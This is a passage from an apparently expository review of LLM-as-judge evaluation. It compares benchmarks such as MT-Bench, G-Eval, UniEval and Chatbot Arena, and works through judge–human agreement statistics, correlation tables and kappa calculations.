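A simulated user replies to what the assistant said instead of following a fixed script. *AMemGym* (2026), a test of long-term memory, combines the two approaches. Each session opens with a fixed message containing the facts the assistant should remember, and a language model improvises the rest of the user's messages. However, a simulated user may not behave like a person. Laban and Hayashi found simulation errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected, but still warn that their conversations are not representative of real ones. *Enjoy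 Your Talk* (2026), which keeps the simulated user, the tested model and the judge separate, recommends using its scores alongside human evaluation.

### Narrower questions for the judge

Most of these benchmarks also replaced MT-Bench's broad question about quality with something more specific. *MT-Bench-101* still uses grades from 1 to 10, but each task has its own guidelines for each grade. Reasoning that one bad reply can ruin a conversation, Bai and colleagues used the lowest grade as a dialogue's score, so grades of 9, 9 and 2 give a 2 instead of the average, 6.7. On 100 dialogues, they found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 87% of the time under these rules. Agreement fell to 77% without the guidelines and to 75% when they averaged the grades.

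In *MultiChallenge*, a person writes a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts. The judge needs only the final reply to answer it. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues report that this judge agreed with human raters on 93.95% of replies. When they instead gave the judge the full conversation and general pass criteria, agreement was 37.33%.

The six models passed only about 23% of the cases, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with the human raters about 77% of the time. The judge did comfortably better than that when it had the specific questions. Without them, its agreement fell far below 77%, so it must have passed most of the replies that people failed. It probably missed the same buried details that the assistants had missed.

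*Hy-MultiTurn* breaks its tasks into 6,317 requirements, each of which a reply either meets or misses. A program checks one of the six task types, and LLM judges check the rest. Ye and colleagues report both a weighted share of the requirements met and a strict score, which counts only replies that meet all of them. In half of the task types, one decisive error, such as recommending the lilies, reduces both scores to zero.

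GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations in July 2026, met every requirement in 41.1% of its replies. It may still have met most of the individual requirements, because tasks have about 30 on average. A model that met each one with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, would meet all 30 only 40% of the time.

Specific questions require someone to know in advance what a good reply must contain. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether assistants clear up problems in scientific requests, gives the judge a description of the problem that the researchers planted in each case. That works for a missing measurement or a nut allergy, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two Hawaii posts is more engaging, the kind of question MT-Bench was built for.

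*ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use other software, uses a method similar to G-Eval. The judge scores each conversation on five qualities, including correctness and efficiency, with a separate call for each. The five scores are then combined in a weighted average, with correctness counting most. The weights make the priorities explicit, whereas MT-Bench's prompt leaves them to the judge.

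*RankJudge* (2026) still has judges compare two whole conversations, but it does so to test the judges. One of the conversations contains a single flawed reply. The judge has to identify the better conversation, the round with the flaw, and the type of flaw from a list of seven. A judge that guessed at random would pick the right conversation half the time, but would get both the conversation and the type of flaw right only about 7% of the time.

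## Correlation of judge scores with human ratings

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval by comparing its scores with existing human ratings of the same texts. They used three public datasets: SummEval for news summaries, Topical-Chat for chatbot replies, and QAGS for the factual accuracy of summaries. On all three, G-Eval with GPT-4 had a higher average rank correlation with the human ratings than any earlier metric they tried, although the true margin on Topical-Chat is probably much smaller than the published one.

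### What people rated

For SummEval, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) picked 100 news articles at random and collected summaries of each from 16 systems that other researchers had released between 2017 and 2019. Three experts who had written papers on summarisation, one of them as part of an undergraduate thesis, rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and fluency is the quality of each sentence. Consistency means that the article supports everything in the summary, and relevance means that the summary picks out the important content. Researchers who test judges on SummEval usually average the three experts' ratings to get the human score.

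In Topical-Chat, people rated dialogue systems' replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness in the facts supplied to the systems. QAGS has human ratings only for consistency, and covers two kinds of summary. Summaries from the CNN/DailyMail news dataset mostly reuse the article's wording, while XSum summaries reword it more.

For SummEval, Liu and colleagues used sample-level correlations, which they calculated across the 16 summaries of each article and then averaged over the 100 articles. The average can hide a lot of variation. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 on half the articles and 0.2 on the rest has the same average as a judge with 0.5 on every article. For Topical-Chat, they compared scores for single replies.

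### G-Eval and UniEval

UniEval was the best earlier metric overall. Zhong, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), and two of them later worked on G-Eval. UniEval is a version of T5, a much smaller language model than GPT-4, trained to answer questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.

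Zhong and colleagues couldn't afford enough human ratings to train on, so they made their own examples. They used reference summaries as good examples and made bad ones by damaging copies. To make a summary incoherent, for instance, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary. To make it less fluent, they repeated, deleted or shuffled some words. They used 30,000 examples per criterion, while G-Eval needs only a written definition of each criterion.

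Liu and colleagues report these average Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

| Collection | UniEval | G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.474 | 0.401 | 0.514 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.417 | 0.585 | 0.588 |
| QAGS | 0.575 | 0.461 | 0.611 |

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, G-Eval did worse than UniEval on both summary collections, so its success there depended on a stronger model. Even with GPT-4, G-Eval was barely better than UniEval at judging coherence, with a correlation of 0.582 against 0.575. Its biggest advantage on SummEval was in relevance, at 0.547 against 0.426.

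The average in the SummEval row also doesn't match the figures for each criterion. GPT-4's correlations for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance were 0.582, 0.507, 0.506 and 0.547, which average 0.536, not 0.514. Liu and colleagues' preprint of May 2023 gave 0.455 for fluency and the same average of 0.514. They most likely updated the fluency result for publication and left the average unchanged, but that explains only part of the difference, because the preprint's four figures average 0.523. If the published figures for each criterion are right, G-Eval's lead over UniEval on SummEval is 0.062 rather than 0.040.

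On Topical-Chat the error may go the other way. Zhong and colleagues reported that UniEval beat the best comparable dialogue metric, USR, by more than 43%. Liu and colleagues give Spearman correlations of 0.403 for USR and 0.417 for UniEval. A 43% improvement over their USR figure would put UniEval at about 0.58, almost level with G-Eval.

A labelling mistake could explain this. The column headings in Liu and colleagues' table are for Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, but the caption lists Spearman's and Kendall's. If the UniEval row follows the caption and the other rows follow the headings, UniEval's Spearman correlation is 0.552. This is a guess, but UniEval's second figure is about a quarter lower than its first, and Kendall's correlation is typically lower than Spearman's by about that much. If the headings are right for every row, the Pearson correlations are 0.575 for G-Eval and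 0.552 for UniEval, which is also a small gap.

On the XSum summaries in QAGS, G-Eval had higher Spearman and Pearson correlations with human ratings than UniEval. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, its Spearman correlation was slightly higher than UniEval's (0.685 against 0.662), but its Pearson correlation was lower (0.631 against 0.682). BARTScore, an older metric based on the probability of the text, had a Pearson correlation of 0.735 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries, higher than either.

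G-Eval modestly improved accuracy overall. Its convenience may matter more, since adding a criterion only requires writing a paragraph. Zhong and colleagues report that UniEval can also handle some criteria it wasn't trained on, but it still has to be trained first.

### What a correlation near 0.5 permits

Kendall's correlation, which is based on pairs, shows more concretely how often G-Eval disagreed with the experts. Liu and colleagues report 0.418 for GPT-4 on SummEval. Leaving ties aside, this means that G-Eval and the experts ranked two summaries of the same article in opposite orders about 29% of the time.

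Comparing two systems over many articles is safer than comparing them on one, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose system A is better than system B, and the judge prefers A's summary on 60% of articles. A test on one article gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. In a test on 100 articles, the judge prefers A on most of them about 97% of the time, provided the errors are independent. If the judge prefers A on only 55% of articles, the 97% falls to about 82%, so systems of similar quality need a larger test.

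Averaging scores over more articles does not remove a judge's systematic errors, and it makes the wrong result look more certain. For example, Liu and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 favours model-written summaries over human-written ones.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges on 12 of the SummEval systems and found that they struggled to separate systems of similar quality. For each system, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores over its 100 summaries. This correlation tended to be lower for systems with higher average human scores.

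Some of this could be a statistical effect. If nearly all of a system's summaries earn a 4 or a 5, a judge's scores have little variation to correlate with. It is still a practical problem, because today's summaries are much better than those of 2019, and developers now mostly need to tell good ones apart. Shen and colleagues suggested scoring the same summaries with two different prompts and bringing in human raters if the results disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but the two sets of scores can also agree and both be wrong.

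A more recent study, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), shows that a judge can be helpful for ranking models but poor at scoring single texts. Five models explained in one sentence what speakers meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the explanations, and people rated 60 of them. The judge's ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, and both put the same two models at the bottom. With only five models, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance.

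On individual excerpts, the judge gave the top coherence score to 59 of the 60 explanations. Its faithfulness scores varied more, but often for reasons the human raters didn't share. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model's explanation described the interviewer as astonished. Human raters gave this explanation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 out of 5 because the interviewer hadn't explicitly said they were astonished. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to eliminate weak models and having people choose among the rest.

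### Problems with the SummEval ratings

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement among SummEval's human raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but also works for more than two raters and for graded scores. After the first round, the three experts had an alpha of only 0.41. They were then shown each other's scores and asked to check the summaries on which their ratings differed by more than two points. After this second round, alpha rose to 0.71.

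Shen and colleagues cite a figure of 0.71 as a sign of high agreement, but the three experts were shown first-round scores before rating again, so their ratings weren't independent. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this could pull the new ratings towards the first-round average, although they encouraged the experts to stay critical. The second round probably also fixed some real mistakes, so the true level of agreement is hard to know.

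Five crowdworkers also rated every summary, following the same instructions as the experts. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' averages. One summary included the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since it was badly written but accurate. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, apparently treating the repetition as a factual error.

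Fabbri and colleagues concluded that the crowdworkers were less reliable, and the example supports that conclusion. But a judge's correlation on SummEval measures how well it matches three specialists, and is weak evidence of how well it would match ordinary readers.

The human ratings for consistency also vary little. Most of the systems averaged more than 4.8 out of 5, so the order of the summaries often depends on small differences between high scores. Noise in those scores lowers the correlation that even an excellent judge could achieve.

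### Judges that mix up the criteria

G-Eval scores each criterion separately, which is only useful if the scores measure different things. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that GPT-3.5's scores on SummEval often didn't. Its scores for one criterion sometimes correlated better with the human ratings of another, and its scores for the four criteria mostly correlated more strongly with each other than the experts' scores did. The researchers also found comments on other criteria in its explanations, and they saw similar problems with GPT-4.

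Hu and colleagues then tested this more directly by editing texts in 18 ways, each designed to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. For example, one text summarized a conversation in which Josh plans to call Brian after work. Changing the summary to say that Josh will not call Brian makes it false but still grammatical, so a judge should lower its score for factual accuracy and keep its score for grammar the same. Across these tests, the judges, including GPT-4, again confused the criteria.

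If a summariser writes fluently but gets facts wrong, and the judge lowers its scores for both fluency and accuracy, a developer who uses those scores to decide what to fix might waste time improving the writing.

Like LLM judges, the crowdworkers who rated summaries for SummEval gave similar ratings across the four criteria. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that an overall impression of each summary influenced all four ratings. The criteria also overlap. When Zhong and colleagues trained a version of UniEval only to recognise relevance, its scores correlated better with the experts' coherence ratings (0.543) than with their relevance ratings (0.463). This may be partly because Zhong's team made irrelevant and incoherent training examples in much the same way, by swapping in sentences from other summaries. Anyone who wants to report criteria separately can check for overlap by comparing each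 set of judge scores with the human ratings for every criterion, not only the matching one.

### Results on other tasks

SummEval, Topical-Chat and QAGS cover only two kinds of text. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (*LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions as the human raters, and told the models to answer without explaining.

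On the 15 sets of graded ratings, GPT-4o had an average Spearman correlation of 0.50, close to G-Eval's result on SummEval. The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| What the judge rated | GPT-4o | One person compared with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on school mathematics problems (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | 0.82 | – |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
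| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.35 | – |
| Chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chatbot replies (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Chinese–English translations (WMT 2023) | 0.17 | – |

The last column shows how well a single human rater matched the combined ratings, for the datasets where Bavaresco and colleagues could estimate it. GPT-4o did better than a single rater on recipes and almost as well on NewsRoom, but much worse on both sets of chatbot replies. Disagreement between people therefore doesn't explain all of its low correlations with human ratings.

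GPT-4o's 0.26 on Topical-Chat is also far below the 0.588 that Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it isn't clear what caused the gap, but a good published result on a dataset doesn't guarantee a good result with another setup. GPT-4o also wasn't always the best choice. The open model Mixtral-8x22B did better on SummEval, reaching 0.54.

GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 on categorical ratings and ranged from 0.84 on one instruction-following test to −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety.

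Correlations for engagingness were low for every model, and all the models matched non-expert raters better than experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts, like the models, may rely more on surface features. The tasks could also explain the difference, since the experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets. The researchers advise testing a judge against human ratings for the particular task before using it.

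*SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested G-Eval on messages from a to-do list app, which are closer to everyday product use. The two tasks were writing a daily pep talk based on the user's progress and goals, and recommending how to organise the user's tasks. The researchers collected 360 human comparisons for each task and measured how well various metrics matched them. On pep talks, G-Eval had a Spearman correlation of 0.19 with probability weighting and 0.41 without it. On recommendations, the correlations were −0.53 and −0.55, meaning that G-Eval tended to give higher scores to the models that people liked less.

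Daynauth and colleagues were presenting a rival method, SLMEval, which scored 0.48 and 0.57. SLMEval had an advantage because it used some human comparisons to adjust its scores, while G-Eval used none. The recommendation task may also be unusual, because eight of the ten other results on it were negative, including some from metrics that have little in common with G-Eval. Still, the results show that G-Eval's performance on news summaries may not carry over to advice or encouragement, where people's preferences are more personal. On FairEval, a public dataset of answers to general questions, G-Eval picked the answer people preferred 45% of the time, and SLMEval did so 58.8% of the time.

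### Comparisons with expert raters

Newer models do not automatically solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated the analyses, with the court's own reasoning for comparison. Among other things, they rated how comprehensively each analysis covered the steps of the legal test, on a scale of 1 to 5.

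On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Yet the judges' scores had correlations with the students' average ratings of only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' scores followed a pattern that models share rather than human judgment.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Their alpha was low because they gave mostly 4s and 5s, just as kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. Even a very good judge might not have correlated strongly with averages of such similar ratings. The judges' greater consistency also didn't extend to conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. The students and the judges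 all gave the same ranking to the three prompts that GPT-5.4 had used.

But noisy human ratings can't explain every low correlation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people rate 300 short answers from GPT-2, a very small model. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is unusually high. Yet the scores from two LLM judges had Pearson correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human average. The judges were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far weaker than those in the legal study. Both tended to score the answers too generously.

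*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to judge formulas that other models had proposed to explain scientific data. The judge checked each formula against a fixed list of requirements taken from the scientific literature, and could run code to test it. On a sample of 135 items, its verdicts on scientific validity agreed with the majority view of five experts with a kappa of 0.82. On a second task, deciding how much of a hidden equation a model had recovered, kappa was 0.84. Both figures were within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

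The judge's task was much narrower here than in the legal study. For example, an expert can state in advance that a formula must not predict a resonance peak that doesn't exist in nature, and a program can help check this. There is no comparable test for whether a legal argument is comprehensive enough to earn a 5 rather than a 4.

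## Agreement between judges and people on which answer is better

The best-known evidence for LLM judges comes from pairwise comparisons, not scores. Zheng and colleagues reported that when neither side declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as two people agreed with each other. With ties included, agreement was about 66%. LMSYS repeated the claim of more than 80% agreement in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), when it published the human votes.

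### The MT-Bench study

Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three small open models, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. This produced 2,400 comparisons, and GPT-4 judged each one with the answers in both orders. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each judged answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions, casting about 3,000 votes in total. Zheng and colleagues paid them $20 for 20 questions, or roughly $35 an hour.

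The raters had nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, including the six factors to consider and the warnings about order and length. But they could skip up to five questions and were asked to use the tie button sparingly. For some questions, such as mathematics, they could also look at a reference solution.

When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. That is plausible when a rater has overlooked a mistake, but a rater might also abandon a sound opinion because the explanation is fluent. The study didn't test whether raters would be as willing to change their vote after reading an explanation of a wrong verdict.

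### With and without ties

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculate it in two ways. The first includes ties, and treats GPT-4's verdict as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed it. On the first question of each conversation, this gives 66% agreement between GPT-4 and people and 63% between two people. The second includes only cases in which both judges picked a winner, which raises the figures to 85% and 81%.

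On follow-up questions, GPT-4's figures were the same, while two people agreed 67% of the time with ties included and 82% without them. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people slightly more often than a second person did on three of the four measures, and slightly less often on the other.

The published vote counts show what the disagreements were about. On opening questions, there were 1,343 pairings of a GPT-4 verdict with a person's vote, and both sides picked a winner in 859 of them. Combining these counts with the agreement rates gives approximate shares for each outcome:

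| Opening questions | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both declared a tie | 12% | 9% |
| One declared a tie, the other picked a winner | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

GPT-4 and people seldom picked opposite winners. In most of their disagreements, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Such disagreements may not matter much when ranking many models, because they can average out, but they matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is noticeably better than the old one.

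The results were similar when GPT-4 graded each answer separately and the researchers turned the grades into comparisons. Agreement with people on opening questions was 85% when ties were excluded and 60% when they were included, partly because two answers often get the same grade. When GPT-4 picked a winner both by grading and by direct comparison, it picked the same one 97% of the time. This supports using single-answer grading, the cheaper method behind the published MT-Bench scores, at least for differences large enough to change the grade.

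### The limit set by human disagreement

A judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B on the same comparison. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so agreement between people is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, compared with 81% between two people, therefore doesn't mean that it judged better than a person.

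To estimate the highest agreement a judge could reach, Zheng and colleagues compared individual votes with the majority of human votes. On opening questions, people matched the majority 90% of the time when ties were excluded and 81% when they were included. Compared with these figures, GPT-4's 85% and 66% seem to leave plenty of room for improvement.

But the majority appears to include the vote being compared with it, which inflates the figures. When a comparison has only two voters and they agree, both match the majority. If they disagree, there is no majority, and the researchers' rule gives each voter half credit. Two people who agree 81% of the time would then match the majority 81% + 9.5% of the time, or 90.5%. The same calculation turns 63% into 81.5%. Both results are almost identical to the published ones, and the follow-up questions show the same pattern. The calculation isn't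 exact, because some comparisons had more than two voters, but the majority figures seem to add very little to the figures for agreement between individuals.

A fairer limit is how often a perfect judge, one that always chose the more popular answer, would agree with a new rater. Leaving ties aside, the 81% agreement between two people narrows this down:

- If people split about 89 to 11 on every comparison, two of them would agree 81% of the time (0.894² + 0.106² ≈ 0.81). A perfect judge would agree with a new rater 89% of the time.
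- If people were unanimous on 62% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 38%, two of them would also agree 81% of the time. But a perfect judge could do no better than 81%, because it would have to guess on the divided ones.

The limit is therefore between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% is within that range, but it excludes the comparisons that GPT-4 called ties, which were probably harder than average.

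Finding the limit more precisely would take more votes per comparison. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that only 761 of the 2,400 comparisons had at least two human votes. On those, they report that people matched the majority 82.7% of the time and GPT-4 67.1%, but the human figure probably has the same problem as the one above. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, counting a tie against a winner as a smaller disagreement than opposite winners. Alpha was 0.478 between people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people. By that measure, a second person predicted another person's choice somewhat better than GPT-4 did, but most of Zheng and colleagues' figures slightly favour GPT-4, so the votes don't clearly show which is the better predictor.

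Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Some of the researchers voted too, and with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with them on 92% of opening questions, compared with 85% for the recruited raters. The researchers may have checked the answers more carefully, or their close work with GPT-4's judgments may have led them to adopt similar standards.

### Close and unequal models

The 85% is an average over very different pairs of models. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair, excluding ties, it ranged from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

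Some of the unequal comparisons were very easy to judge. LLaMA-13B had not been trained to follow instructions. In one example, when asked for three ways that bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life, it repeated variations of "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B discussed interest rates, inflation and jobs. Almost any judge would choose Vicuna's answer, so pairs like this raise average agreement without showing much about the judge.

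For a developer comparing two good models, the 70% is probably a better guide. Guessing would give 50% agreement on these comparisons, so 70% means a kappa of only 0.40 if A and B win equally often. Some of the disagreement may not be GPT-4's error, since people also tend to disagree when two answers are about equally good. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with each other on each pair of models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

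### Votes from Chatbot Arena

The MT-Bench raters judged set questions, while visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own and learn the models' names only after voting. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the site has four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Zheng and colleagues treated the last two as ties. They took about 3,000 votes on single-turn conversations, from 2,114 internet addresses, and had three models judge the same answers:

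| Judge | Agreement with visitors, ties left out | Agreement with visitors, ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 54% |
| Claude | 84% | 53% |

GPT-4's results are close to those on MT-Bench. This is a useful check because the visitors never saw GPT-4's verdicts, so its explanations can't have influenced their votes. There is no figure for agreement between visitors because each conversation has only one voter.

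The other two judges show how leaving out ties can make a judge look better than it is. Claude looks almost as good as GPT-4 in the first column, but that column covers only 1,475 of its verdicts, compared with 1,944 of GPT-4's. Claude's verdict often changed with the order of the answers, and each change counted as a tie. Leaving out ties can therefore remove the hard comparisons on which a judge is unreliable. Similarly, after Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 Arena votes, it agreed with visitors 85.5% of the time without ties but only 56.8% with them.

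*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper about the platform, compares GPT-4 and ordinary visitors with more careful raters. Graduate students at UC Berkeley re-judged a random sample of battles without knowing which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, two of these experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with them 81.0% and 78.5% of the time. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them almost as often, 76.3% and 79.3% of the time. Agreement between ordinary visitors and the experts ranged from 72.8% to 83.1%.

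GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as an ordinary visitor did, and clearly less often than a second expert did in one of the two comparisons. The paper attributes the visitors' lower agreement with the experts mostly to mistakes and missed factual errors, and disagreement between the experts mostly to questions with no single right answer.

These percentages also need a baseline. One expert preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 89.4% of its comparisons with Llama-2-13B. A judge that always voted for GPT-4 Turbo would have agreed with that expert about 89% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. Kappa doesn't necessarily correct for this, because if the labels are the positions A and B, and each model appears in each position equally often, chance agreement is 50% however unequal the models are.

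### A less favourable result

GPT-4 did much worse in *TencentLLMEval* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a study at Tencent in which three people judged each comparison of answers from 11 models. Individual raters agreed with each other 63% of the time, about as often as the MT-Bench raters did when ties are counted. When GPT-4 graded each answer separately, it agreed with the human majority only 41% of the time. For direct comparisons, the paper reports average agreement of 36%, but its figures for the six types of task average 43%, so the 36% is probably a mistake.

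The labels explain some of the low agreement. Raters had to say whether tied answers were equally good or equally bad, which gave them another way to disagree. When answers were graded separately, one counted as better only if it led by more than two points out of ten, so an 8 and a 6 became a tie. But people used the same four labels and still agreed far more often.

The gap varied with the task. In text generation, people agreed with each other 59% of the time, and GPT-4's comparisons matched their majority 49% of the time. In reasoning, the figures were 81% and 45%. Xie and colleagues say that GPT-4 couldn't solve some of the reasoning problems and missed small errors in the working that people caught easily. In long conversations, people agreed only 44% of the time, and GPT-4 matched the majority 25% of the time. GPT-4's near-human agreement on MT-Bench did not carry over to this broader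 set of tasks.

### Newer judges on the MT-Bench votes

In tests run in March and April 2026, *Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges with human labels on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The judges ranged from small open models to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each gave one verdict per comparison at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning turned off or limited where possible. Raw agreement, which the paper calls exact match, ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51.

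The paper's explanation for the gap is that MT-Bench has three balanced labels (A, B and tie), so chance agreement is about one third and 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The kappa formula gives a different answer:

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

Even if ties are left out and chance agreement is 50%, kappa would be 0.70. Chance correction alone doesn't explain the gap.

Judging from the appendix, a better explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Exact match excludes comparisons that people called ties. Kappa apparently includes them, since the paper describes it as the standard formula and doesn't mention excluding ties. If so, the two figures shouldn't be combined in one formula, and the chance agreement of 0.69 that they imply for Gemini 3.1 Pro has no clear meaning.

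A rough calculation supports this explanation. The vote counts in the original study imply that people declared ties about 21% of the time. Suppose a judge never declares a tie and matches 85% of the labels that aren't ties. Its overall agreement is then 0.79 × 0.85, or about 0.67. If A and B are equally common, chance agreement is about 0.40 and kappa is about 0.46, which is well inside the published range.

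The same calculation works for individual judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an exact match of 0.832, it predicts a kappa of about 0.43 and a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.42, close to the published values of 0.435 and 0.418. The paper doesn't report how often each judge declared a tie, so this is an inference, but it fits the numbers much better than the paper's own explanation.

Small differences in kappa may reflect how often a judge declares ties. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same exact-match scores, 0.843 and 0.841, but their kappas were 0.440 and 0.465, which put them eight places apart in the ranking. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested judges on advertising in chatbot answers, similarly warns that large differences in the use of ties change both raw agreement and kappa.

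With ties counted, the best judges of early 2026 appear to match these votes about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, or as a second person would. GPT-4's 66% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. On the same assumption, the 63% and 67% agreement between two people gives about 0.45 and 0.5. The comparison is approximate because GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, while the newer judges gave a single verdict.

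One possible reason is that the judges are close to the limit of what these labels can measure. The 21 judges differ widely in ability, and their kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, but they all fall within a narrow range on MT-Bench. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had a kappa of only 0.39 on MT-Bench but reached 0.81 in *Judge's Verdict*, on a dataset where people's kappa with each other averaged 0.80. Much of the difference between those two scores seems to come from the labels.

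Still, this is an inference, and the judges may have room to improve. If two people agree about 65% of the time with ties counted, a perfect judge could agree with a new rater from 65% to about 79% of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread. The newer judges are probably near 67%. *Reliability without Validity* also doesn't explain how it combined several people's votes into one label, which affects how noisy the labels are.

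*Beyond correlation* (2024) shows that when people disagree a lot, even a random labeller can seem to match them as well as they match each other. A judge's systematic errors show up on the items where people are confident. Identifying those items in MT-Bench would require several human votes per comparison, but most comparisons have one or none.

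## Experiments on the prompt and the scoring rule

G-Eval combines a written description of the task and criterion, generated evaluation steps, and a final score that weights each possible score by its probability. To see how much each part contributes, Liu and colleagues removed parts and had GPT-4 score the SummEval summaries again. GPT-4's scores stayed almost as close to the human ratings without the steps or the probability weighting, while the written description made more difference.

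### Removing parts of G-Eval

These are the average Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

| Version | Published average | Average recalculated from the four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| No evaluation steps | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| No probability weighting | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Bare request for a score | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The other published averages, like the one for G-Eval's main result, don't match the figures for the four criteria. Removing the steps or the weighting lowers the average by less than 0.02 in both columns.

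The bare prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5 on a named quality, with no definition and no steps. Its average is lower than that of the version without steps, by 0.021 on the published figures and about 0.055 on the recalculated ones. Consistency falls most, from 0.493 to 0.421. The word "consistency" could ordinarily mean an even style, but SummEval's annotators used it for factual support, so GPT-4 may have needed the definition to know what to rate.

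The generated steps appeared to help most on fluency, where the result rose from 0.483 to 0.506. On the other three criteria, they added between 0.009 and 0.018. However, Chiang and Lee found that the fluency results Liu and colleagues released came from a prompt without generated steps. If the published 0.506 comes from those results, the steps can't have caused the fluency gain.

Probability weighting did more for GPT-3.5, raising its average from 0.346 to 0.401. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the judge.

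### Why Kendall's correlation moved the other way

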